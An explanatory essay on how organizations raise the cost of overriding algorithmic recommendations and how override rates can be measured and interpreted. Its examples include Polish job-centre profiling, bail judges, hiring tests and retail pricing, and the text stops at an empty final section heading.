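# How organizations discourage staff from overriding algorithmic decisions

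## What counts as an override, and what an override rate measures

Many organizations use an algorithm to recommend a decision and leave an employee free to decide otherwise. Judges see a risk score before they release or detain a defendant, and child-protection staff see one before they choose which families to investigate. Governments often treat this freedom as the safeguard against bad software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that take this approach and argued that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An employee who rejects a recommendation may also have to write an explanation or answer to a supervisor, and may fall behind on a quota. If these burdens are heavy enough, people will approve decisions they believe to be wrong.

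Poland ran a system of this kind from 2014 to 2019. The Ministry of Labor and Social Policy gave job centers software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software scored 24 items. Eight, including age, education and length of unemployment, came from the job center's records, and a counselor filled in the rest during an interview. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet-research institute HIIG, the software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III could not join most training and job programs.

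Counselors could change the profile before approving it, but very rarely did. In a 2015 letter to the heads of job centers, the ministry put the share of altered profiles at 0.58%, or about 1 in 170, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Tarkowski, in *Poland*, a chapter for the research group AlgorithmWatch, also gives a figure below 1%, but it too comes from official data, so it isn't an independent check. In the same letter, the ministry reported that 49.3% of counselors had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with a low override rate because caseloads were large. The average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is a little more than one.

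Counselors were reluctant to change profiles partly because they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect afterwards. The software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Counselors already had little time with each person, and in 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes or less. The digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation (2016) based its October 2015 report on the system on statistics from 100 job centers and interviews with officials and unemployed people. One short-staffed office in that research was handling 60 to 70 people a day.

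Deference to the machine explains another part. The HIIG article reports that many clerks saw the computer as the definitive decision-maker. However, GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-center staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. This is only weak evidence that they disagreed with its categories, since a counselor can find a tool useless and still think most of its categories are right.

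### Overrides and disagreements

The profile that the Polish software produced was a *recommendation*: an algorithm's output, whether a score, a date, a ranking or a proposed action, that a person may accept or reject. The counselor was the *reviewer*, the person with authority to accept or reject it. An *override* is a recorded decision that departs from the recommendation. Two rates follow, and they are easy to confuse:

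- override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations reviewed
- disagreement rate = recommendations the reviewer believes to be wrong ÷ all recommendations reviewed

If reviewers override only when they disagree, an override rate such as the ministry's 0.58% equals the disagreement rate multiplied by the share of disagreements they act on. Counselors would produce that rate if they thought 1 profile in 170 was wrong and changed every one of those, or if they thought 1 in 5 was wrong and changed about 3% of those.

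Databases record overrides but may not record disagreements. To find disagreements, researchers can ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the recommendation. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) proposes a method that starts from records of this kind. A person decides a set of cases alone, states how confident they are in each decision, then sees the algorithm's advice and accepts or rejects it. Researchers use these records to estimate p(a|x), the probability that the person accepts a recommendation that contradicts their first judgment, given a case with features x. This is more informative than a raw acceptance rate because it leaves out the cases where the person and the algorithm agreed from the start. However, someone who accepts contradicting advice may have learned something from it and changed their mind,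 in which case they no longer disagree. The disagreement rate therefore has to be based on what the reviewer believes when making the decision, after seeing the recommendation.

Researchers can also study reviewers' conversations. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When the caseworkers diverged from a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and particular risk factors.

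A reviewer can also accept the prediction but object to the recommendation. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied Sweden's public employment service, where an algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends support programs for those at highest risk of long-term unemployment. The people at highest risk are not necessarily those a program helps most, so a caseworker may agree with the risk estimate and still think the program would do little for that jobseeker. That counts as disagreement, but it is not evidence that the prediction is wrong.

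### Why reviewers accept

The simplest reason for staff to accept a recommendation is that it looks right, but they may also accept it because it is convenient. One Polish counselor saw an advantage in profile III because "I don't have to take care of them", which left her more time for people she thought she could help.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A reviewer with this bias misses an error that a closer look would have caught, or drops a sound objection because the computer produced a different answer. The reviewer feels no conflict when approving the recommendation.

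Other reviewers think the recommendation is wrong but approve it anyway because of the *cost of overriding*, meaning the extra effort, time, explanation, discipline or blame they would personally face if they overrode it instead of accepting it. Only this kind of acceptance results from organizational pressure in the strict sense. Training in how to spot errors may help against automation bias, but it does little for a counselor who has already spotted the error and does not want to write the justification.

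Staff who trust an algorithm too much and staff who suppress their disagreement both accept its decisions, so an outside observer can't tell them apart. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar notice *Human in the loop* describes the Polish research as evidence that frontline staff over-rely on algorithmic advice, but "over-rely" doesn't specify the cause. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limits of the people doing the oversight and had neglected their circumstances. Its study of the Polish job centers identifies four groups of factors that shaped oversight, relating to policy, the organization, professionalism and the technology. These findings make it hard to attribute the low override rate to misplaced trust alone. But neither the ministry's figure nor the reported reasons show how many profiles staff accepted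 because they agreed, trusted the algorithm too much, or were reluctant to override it.

The boundary is also harder to draw in practice. A counselor with four minutes for an interview may never form their own view, in which case there is no disagreement to suppress. The organization has still contributed to the low override rate by making disagreement less likely.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's recommendation even when the algorithm performs better. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the Polish profiling algorithm ran on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Because the definition requires that the algorithm perform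 better, a counselor who distrusted this one was not showing algorithm aversion and may have been right.

The wish to save effort can lead people either to ignore an algorithm's advice or to approve it, depending on the *default*, the outcome that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing further. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts spend time and effort reconciling advice that contradicts their own judgment, and may ignore the advice altogether when this becomes too much. An expert who has already reached a conclusion saves effort by ignoring the software. Counselors in the Polish job centers had a finished profile on the screen, so they saved effort by approving it.

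### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a distinction that fits these cases well. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, while *real authority* belongs to whoever's judgment prevails. A manager who signs every proposal from a better-informed subordinate has formal authority but has largely given up real authority.

Polish counselors had formal authority to change a profile, but GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) describes this power as reserved for exceptional circumstances. For example, the ministry's training manual said a counselor might step in if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. The officials who had set the scoring rules held most of the real authority over the category. They kept those rules confidential, and the criteria remained unclear even to the staff who did the profiling.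 *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with both the competence and the authority to change an algorithm's output. A counselor who did not know how the software had arrived at profile III was poorly placed to say that it was wrong, even if the rules allowed them to change it.

A reviewer's real authority depends on whose view prevails when the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm, so the override rate alone does not measure it. A reviewer who agrees with 99 recommendations in 100, and can reject the other one without trouble, has real authority over all of them.

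### Hard cases

*Partial edits.* The Swedish service recommends either independent job search or a program, which may be job-search assistance or something more intensive. If a caseworker moves someone from job-search assistance to intensive support, the change would count as an override if the agency records three possible outcomes, but not if it records only program or no program. The override rate therefore depends on how the agency set up its database. The problem is worse for dates and amounts, because a plain count treats a one-day change like a one-month change. It makes sense to count any edit that alters what happens to the person as an override, and to record how large the edit was.

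Staff can sometimes give people services their assigned category doesn't normally allow without overriding the category. Polish law let job centers give people in profile I some services meant for profile II in exceptional cases. One manager called this "picking raisins" and encouraged it because motivated clients raised the office's efficiency figures. The profile stayed as the software had set it, so there was no override.

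The child-welfare staff whom Eiermann and colleagues studied paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. It is hard to say what would count as overriding a middle score, because it doesn't propose a clear action. An agency that wants an override rate has to decide first which scores call for which action, and should leave the other cases out of the count.

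*Changed inputs.* The Polish questionnaire listed 22 reasons why a person might find it difficult to take up work, but homelessness was not among them, so counselors chose substitutes. One ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the only real problem, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. These answers affected the score, so a counselor who wanted a particular profile could choose answers that produced it and then approve the result. The database would show an acceptance, and the definition would not count this as an override because the recorded decision matched the recommendation. The counselor's judgment still determined the profile, so the 0.58% understates counselors' influence.

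Some changed inputs are corrections rather than disguised overrides. A caseworker who corrects a wrong date of birth and accepts the new score has improved the recommendation. To tell corrections from attempts to steer the score, an agency would need to keep the earlier answers and score, along with the reason for the change.

*Cases that never reach the reviewer.* Sometimes the person who notices a problem has no power to fix it. Unemployed people in Poland had no right to appeal their profile and could ask for a new one only if their circumstances had changed. Some did not know which profile they had. Staff can be in a similar position. If only a supervisor may depart from a recommendation, a junior employee who sees a mistake may decide it is not worth raising, and the supervisor then never reviews the case. The override rate will not reflect the employee's objection. An agency that counts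 only reviewed cases will leave the case out, and one that logs every unchallenged recommendation as accepted will report a lower rate.

*Refused assignments.* A courier who declines a job proposed by a delivery app is, in form, rejecting a recommendation. But the courier is deciding about their own labor rather than reviewing a decision about somebody else, and the app can offer the same job to the next courier. They may have no objection to the algorithm's choice and decline because the pay is low or the shift is nearly over. The *acceptance rate* in gig work, the share of offered jobs that a worker takes, therefore can't simply be subtracted from 100% to get an override rate. In both cases, though, a company can penalize people for saying no.

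## How a personal cost changes the decision to override

Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Overriding it improves the decision by B if the recommendation was wrong and does harm L if it was right. Overriding also has a personal cost c for the reviewer in either case. For a Polish job-center counselor, c was the time spent typing a justification, plus any worry about the ministry reading it.

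The reviewer overrides when the expected gain is larger than the personal cost:

pB − (1 − p)L > c

Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

If overriding has no personal cost (c = 0) and a correct override does as much good as a mistaken one does harm (B = L), the threshold is one half, so the reviewer overrides any recommendation that seems more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override would do three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.75 even when c is zero. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation they think is probably wrong may therefore be trying to avoid that harm rather than a personal cost.

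Raising c raises the threshold. Once c is as large as B, the threshold reaches 1, and the reviewer accepts even recommendations they know to be wrong. B and L measure how much the outcome matters to the reviewer, which may be much less than it matters to the person whose case it is. A counselor who gains little from correcting a profile has a small B, so a few minutes of typing may deter them.

### A worked example

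Take 1,000 recommendations, with B and L both equal to 10, and assume for now that the reviewer's estimates of p are accurate. The cases fall into four groups:

| Cases | p | Wrong recommendations | Expected gain from overriding one case, before c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.02 | 16 | −9.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | −4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 36 | +2 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | +8 |

At c = 0, the reviewer overrides all 100 recommendations in the last two groups. Of these overrides, 72 are right and 28 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The reviewer also accepts 46 wrong recommendations in the first two groups, so 74 final decisions are wrong.

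When c is 6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the reviewer no longer overrides in the 60 cases where p is 0.6, because the expected gain of 2 is less than the cost of 6. That leaves 40 overrides, of which 36 are right, and total errors rise to 86. The disagreement rate stays at 10%, since the reviewer still believes the same 100 recommendations are wrong, but the override rate falls from 10% to 4%. At a cost of 8 or more, the overrides stop and all 118 wrong recommendations take effect, as they would if nobody reviewed them.

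When the cost rises from c = 0 to c = 6, the share of wrong decisions among accepted cases rises from 5.1% (46 of 900) to 8.5% (82 of 960). A manager who checks only the overrides would miss this and think that the cost had helped, because the share of overrides that are right rises from 72% to 90%. That share rises because the cost removes the overrides that the reviewer was least sure about, which were right only 60% of the time. Overriding was still the better choice in those cases, since accepting the same recommendations is right only 40% of the time.

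Researchers who study police searches call this problem *infra-marginality*. They want to know how much suspicion officers require before searching a driver, but they observe the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which some drivers have a 5% chance of carrying contraband and others a 75% chance. An officer who searches anyone above 10% and an officer who searches only those above 70% will both have a hit rate of 75%. Hit rates can also mislead about which group officers search on less suspicion. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs a case in which officers require less suspicion to search one group than another (25% against 30%) but still find contraband more often in the first group. The share of overrides that turn out right is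 also a hit rate, so it is a poor guide to how sure reviewers had to be before overriding.

### When a recommendation changes what the reviewer wants

So far c has been a fixed burden, such as a form to fill in. Blame is different because reviewers usually face it only if the override turns out badly. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) build on a model of this situation that they first set out in 2022. It is a principal–agent model, the standard way economists describe one party delegating a decision to another. The principal is the organization that designs the algorithm, and the agent is the reviewer.

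The agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as detaining a defendant or releasing them. The agent and the principal agree on how bad each kind of error is. The agent and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks, and the agent interprets the recommendation correctly. With only these assumptions, a recommendation would affect only the agent's beliefs and could never make decisions worse on average.

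The model adds an extra loss, Δ, which the agent suffers from an error made against the recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant whom the software rated as dangerous may fear an audit if the defendant commits a crime. The same mistake is easier to defend if the software had recommended release. The principal doesn't share this extra loss. In the notation used above, the agent overrides when

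p > (L + Δ) / (B + L + Δ)

where p is the agent's estimate after seeing the recommendation. With B and L at 10, a Δ of 30 produces a threshold of 0.8, the same as a fixed cost of 6. The two differ when the reviewer is certain. Someone who knows that a recommendation is wrong runs no risk of Δ and will override it, whereas a large enough fixed cost stops them even then.

An organization may produce this effect without penalizing anyone. People tend to treat a recommendation as a reference point and to feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the reviewer behaves as though Δ equaled L. In the worked example, the threshold is then 0.67, so the reviewer would not make the 60 overrides at p = 0.6.

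The main result is that when overriding carries a higher personal cost (Δ), the reviewer follows recommendations more often and the organization's expected loss rises or stays the same. Reviewers bring their own information into the decision by overriding, so a higher Δ keeps some of that information out. If Δ is large enough, the organization can do worse with an algorithm than without one.

In a stylized example from the model, the reviewer and the algorithm each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the risky action turns out badly whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Both kinds of error are equally bad. Either one deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time. If the algorithm recommends the risky action when its number is below one half and the safe action otherwise, and the reviewer combines this recommendation with their own number, the error rate falls to 12.5%.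 If Δ is so large for both actions that the reviewer practically never overrides, the error rate returns to 25%, because the reviewer's number no longer affects the decision.

### Withholding some recommendations

One remedy in the model is for the algorithm to make no recommendation in some cases. In the example, suppose it does this when its number is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the reviewer faces no extra loss for errors in those cases. The reviewer decides them alone and follows the algorithm in the rest. Errors fall back to 12.5%, even though Δ is as large as before. More generally, if the reviewer faces no extra loss when there is no recommendation, the designer can always find a policy that does at least as well as the reviewer alone and the algorithm alone. Roughly, the algorithm should make a recommendation only when following it would probably be better than the reviewer's unaided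 decision.

The best recommendation is therefore not always the decision the algorithm would make by itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, reach a similar conclusion for sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment. In their model, the reviewer follows the algorithm with some fixed probability and otherwise, for unspecified reasons, does what they did before. An algorithm designed on the assumption that reviewers will always follow it can then perform far worse than the existing practice, even if they rarely deviate.

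McLaughlin and Spiess tested several designs in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), and the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type. Everyone could see how the two combined to make an applicant good or bad. Engineering applicants were always good. The percentages of correct decisions were:

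| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| "Predictive": the algorithm's own best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| "Triage": the best guess, withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| "Complementary": the best guess for sales and communications applicants only, shown for everyone | 81.6% |
| "Complementary triage": the complementary design, withheld for two types | 80.1% |

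Withholding recommendations helped compared with the plain predictive algorithm. The complementary algorithm, which always gave a recommendation, scored highest, but its lead over the version with withholding was not statistically significant. It did well because participants already knew to hire engineers, so its recommendations could focus on the applicants they were unsure about.

That design depends on people being free to override. The complementary algorithm recommended against one personality type in which most applicants were good, assuming participants would hire the engineers anyway. Participants overrode it in 25.6% of decisions, against 19.7% for the predictive algorithm. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in only 72% of cases, compared with 76% for the predictive algorithm. However, participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment had a chance at a $2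 bonus for a correct decision and faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. The experiment therefore supports designing recommendations around what people already know, but it doesn't show how well withholding counteracts blame.

People also probably don't treat silence as neutral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI system that withheld some predictions and notified them when it did. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions, but it also increased false negatives, perhaps because some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compared letting a learned rule decide when to show people supporting information with letting them request it. The rule improved performance more in some tasks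 than in others, possibly because people are less inclined to follow advice they did not ask for.

### When a cost reduces errors

The worked example assumed that the reviewer judges p accurately, but some reviewers may not. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that overconfidence in human performance could be one reason people reject an algorithm's advice. Experience may not correct this. In theoretical work that they also discuss, De Véricourt and Gurkan consider a decision-maker who sees results only after choosing to act, like a doctor who learns whether a patient had cancer only after ordering a biopsy. Such a person may never find out how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely. There is also field evidence that overrides can lower performance on average.

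In the same 1,000 cases, an overconfident reviewer might put the chance of error at 0.55 for the 100 recommendations where it is actually 0.3, and judge the rest accurately. At c = 0, this reviewer overrides 200 recommendations and is right about only 102 of them. Total errors come to 114, barely fewer than the 118 from accepting everything. A cost of 1.5 raises the threshold to 0.575, so the reviewer stops overriding the 100 misjudged recommendations but still overrides the other 100, and total errors fall to 74.

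This works only because the reviewer was least sure about the overrides that deserved to go. If the reviewer puts the chance at 0.95 instead, the same cost changes nothing, and a larger one does harm:

| Reviewer's estimate for the 100 cases where p is really 0.3 | Errors at c = 0 | Errors at c = 1.5 | Errors at c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accurate) | 74 | 74 | 86 |
| 0.55 (mildly overconfident) | 114 | 74 | 86 |
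| 0.95 (very overconfident) | 114 | 114 | 126 |

An organization might also want overriding to be burdensome because its staff's priorities differ from its own. A reviewer may override to save effort or to favor someone they like, and a higher threshold for overriding would prevent some of these overrides. *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) models an employer who delegates to a better-informed employee and can attach burdens, such as bureaucratic procedures, to particular choices. The procedures bring the employer no direct benefit, yet they can be part of the best available contract.

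In both situations, the right cost depends on which overrides it would remove. At c = 6, the very overconfident reviewer in the table still makes the 100 bad overrides, because they feel sure of them, but drops the 60 worthwhile ones. This results in 126 errors, more than if the organization removed the reviewer and applied every recommendation automatically.

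## Why managers limit staff discretion

In the worked example, the very overconfident reviewer who could override at no personal cost made almost as many errors as an organization that applied every recommendation automatically. A manager who employs such people may reasonably want fewer overrides. The usual argument for restriction goes like this:

1. Overrides lower the measured result on average.
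2. The measured result is what matters.
3. Managers cannot tell good overrides from bad ones in advance.
4. The organization should therefore limit overrides.

Each of the three premises holds in some workplaces and fails in others.

### Do overrides make results worse?

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception for each pairing of a hired applicant with a higher-rated one in the same pool who was not hired. On average, managers made 22% of the maximum number of exceptions they could have made. This is not an override rate, because hiring one yellow applicant ahead of ten greens counts as ten exceptions.

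The firms wanted workers who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks of that time in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer. But when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed for 6–7% less time than those of colleagues at the same location.

Exception rates were not randomly assigned, so this could have other explanations. The data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would look like one who had passed them over. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. These applicants stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them.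 Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score. The economists used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if other judges had released them.

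The study then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so judges did worse only if they chose the wrong people to release, not because they were more lenient than the algorithm's designers. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although the standard error on that figure is 14 points.

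In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary, the merchants did so 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (2026), Zhao, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to different rules for overriding an automated restocking system. Workers who could override it without restriction reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%.

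Overrides do not always make average results worse, though. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country and managers can discount the product further. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the company blocked every price change that managers proposed for a randomly chosen group of these products. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking had no statistically significant effect on profit.

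### Is the measured result the right one?

In the same experiment, blocking the managers' changes reduced revenue on those products by 38%. A company would therefore consider the overrides valuable if it judged managers by revenue, but would find no clear effect if it judged them by profit.

The bail results also depend on whether one counts the rate of misconduct or the number of people who commit it. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. By that estimate, releasing everyone would lower the rate but raise the number of people committing misconduct from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free. Whether this is better depends on how much harm the extra misconduct does compared with jailing 17 people who have not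 been convicted.

The main objection to restricting overrides is that an employer's measured goal may differ from the interests of the person affected. An insurer saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner, even if the patient isn't ready. The hiring firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study wanted workers to stay, but someone who leaves after three months for a better job hasn't made a mistake. Rejected applicants don't appear in the results. A manager who hired someone with a poor test score might have helped that person a lot, but the firm's data would show only how long the person stayed.

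Many of these comparisons are also biased toward the algorithm, because developers usually train it to predict the same outcome that the organization later uses to judge overrides. The company behind the hiring test, for example, built it by matching applicants' answers with their later performance, and advertised its ability to reduce turnover. A reviewer who considers factors other than that outcome will tend to score worse than the algorithm, even if those factors are worth considering.

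This objection has little force against the car-parts retailer, where profit is a reasonable measure of whether merchants stock the right parts. In the city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims was exceeding their authority. The economists also tried several other measures, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. For hiring, Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got faster workers in return. These checks make it less likely that the reviewers were successfully pursuing some other goal of the organization, but they can't show that the organization's goal was right for the applicant or the defendant.

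### Can managers tell good overrides from bad ones?

An organization that can identify bad overrides can block those and allow the rest, as Zalando could to a useful extent. Huelden and colleagues ranked managers' price changes by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. In their smaller experiment, which used only the bottom half of this ranking, blocking the changes raised profit on the affected products by 237%. In the larger experiment, blocking changes from the top half reduced profit. The bad overrides occurred partly because managers set the same discount in every country, even where demand differed.

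The type of case can also indicate whether an override is likely to help. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful. The retailer could have let merchants override the tool for new products only. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that restricted overrides brought larger gains for products in their growth stage.

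Good reviewers are hard to identify. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and this was not just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise). But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify that 10% with confidence. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict skill. The only background characteristic that helped identify the better judges was police experience, as former officers were less likely to be among them.

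Judges' override rates did not predict their skill either. But in hiring, the managers who made the most exceptions had the worst results. An employer therefore can't assume that a high override rate means poor judgment without checking how the overrides turned out.

The better judges differed from the others mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting bail, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. This suggests that training judges could be an alternative to restricting their discretion, although the study did not test whether training would improve the weaker judges' decisions.

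Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before a reelection vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates changed little, so the pressure to follow recommendations did not produce better decisions.

### Knowing more and wanting the same thing

In economic theory, discretion is worth granting when a worker knows more than the organization and shares its aims. In work that began in the 1970s, Bengt Holmström analyzed a principal who chooses a range of permitted actions and lets a better-informed agent pick one. The closer the agent's aims are to the principal's, the wider the range should be. Aghion and Tirole added that people who expect their judgment to prevail have more reason to gather information.

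Hoffman and colleagues applied this theory to hiring. In their model, a manager's payoff from hiring a particular applicant is

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is the applicant's appeal to the manager for other reasons, and k is the weight the manager gives to those reasons. The manager sees the test result and also gets an imperfect impression of a, for instance from an interview. The term b covers favoritism, such as a liking for people with the same hobbies, but also honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in one's ability to read candidates. Managers make more exceptions if k is higher, and also if their impressions of a are more accurate. A firm that sees only the number of exceptions can't tell which it is dealing with, so the researchers had to look at how long the hires stayed.

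Staff often do have knowledge that the software lacks. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for such knowledge in a college-advising program at Georgia State University. The university took part in a randomized trial in which 520 students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at academic risk, and 517 received standard advising. Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with the first group and recorded what they did in each, using a list of 20 interventions such as correcting a schedule or referring the student to career counseling.

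The researchers tested whether an advisor's choice of intervention was related to the student's later grades or persistence in college, after accounting for all the data available to an algorithm. If it was, the advisor may have been acting on information the algorithm lacked. They found this relationship for five types of intervention, which made up about two-thirds of all interventions. The advisors' notes mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

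This supports the idea that advisors knew more, but it doesn't prove that they used the knowledge well. Schechtman and colleagues show that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting. With 20 interventions and more than one outcome to test, one or two could have passed by chance. The program raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but the trial compared two kinds of advising, so it can't isolate the effect of discretion. The advisors were also deciding how to help students, which leaves more room for personal knowledge than deciding whether to accept or override a recommendation.

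### A limited allowance of overrides

An employer who thinks that staff have useful knowledge but override the system too often can cap the number of overrides. Zhao and colleagues tested this in their vending-machine experiment by letting one group of workers reduce the system's stock orders for at most two products per machine. These workers cut inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much as the group with unlimited overrides, but without harming sales, because they chose better products to override.

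With a cap on overrides, managers don't have to tell good overrides from bad ones, because workers choose which ones to make. As with a personal disincentive to override, this only works if workers are more confident about their good overrides than their bad ones. Gains in the experiment were largest for experienced workers and for products on which workers had strong incentives.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out when a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, two households in need arrive in each period, but only one place is available, for example in transitional housing. By default, the place goes to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override this and give it to the other household, which raises total welfare if that household would benefit more. The caseworker has K overrides for T periods. In each period,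 they see the gain from an override, Δ, and decide whether to use one or save it.

The best policy is to override whenever

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here V is the total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods left, including the current one, and k overrides left. The right-hand side is the value of carrying one more override into the remaining periods. It plays the same role as the personal cost c in the earlier model, but c was the time spent filling in a form, which is unrelated to the stakes of the case. By using up an override, the caseworker gives up the good it could have done for someone else.

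A caseworker who has one override to use over two periods should use it on the first case only if the gain exceeds the average gain expected from the second. Suppose an override gains nothing in half of all cases, 10 in a quarter and 14 in a quarter. The average is 6, so the caseworker should use the override on the first case if it offers a gain of either 10 or 14. If the possible gains are 4 and 20 instead, the average is still 6, but the caseworker should save the override for the second case if the first offers a gain of only 4.

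Multiplying all the gains by 100 would also multiply the threshold by 100, and the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. When most gains are modest and a few are enormous, the best policy is to save overrides for the rare cases with enormous gains and use more of them toward the end. An office with an allowance might therefore have a low override rate for months even though its staff often disagree with the default and the stakes are high.

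One study used data from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no formal cap. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 household characteristics, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override. The odds that a caseworker chose a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were about 5% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

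These patterns fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Caseworkers would respond to free places even if they had never thought about an allowance, and households that wait over a weekend may arrive on Monday with more unusual needs. The vending-machine experiment is better evidence on caps because its workers faced an actual cap.

The model also assumes that gains are independent from one period to the next, but an algorithm's errors may come in clusters. If a data fault made the restocking system order too much of ten products for one machine, a worker allowed two downward overrides could correct only two of the orders. An organization that caps overrides would need some way to suspend the cap when the algorithm fails.

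### Motives other than accuracy

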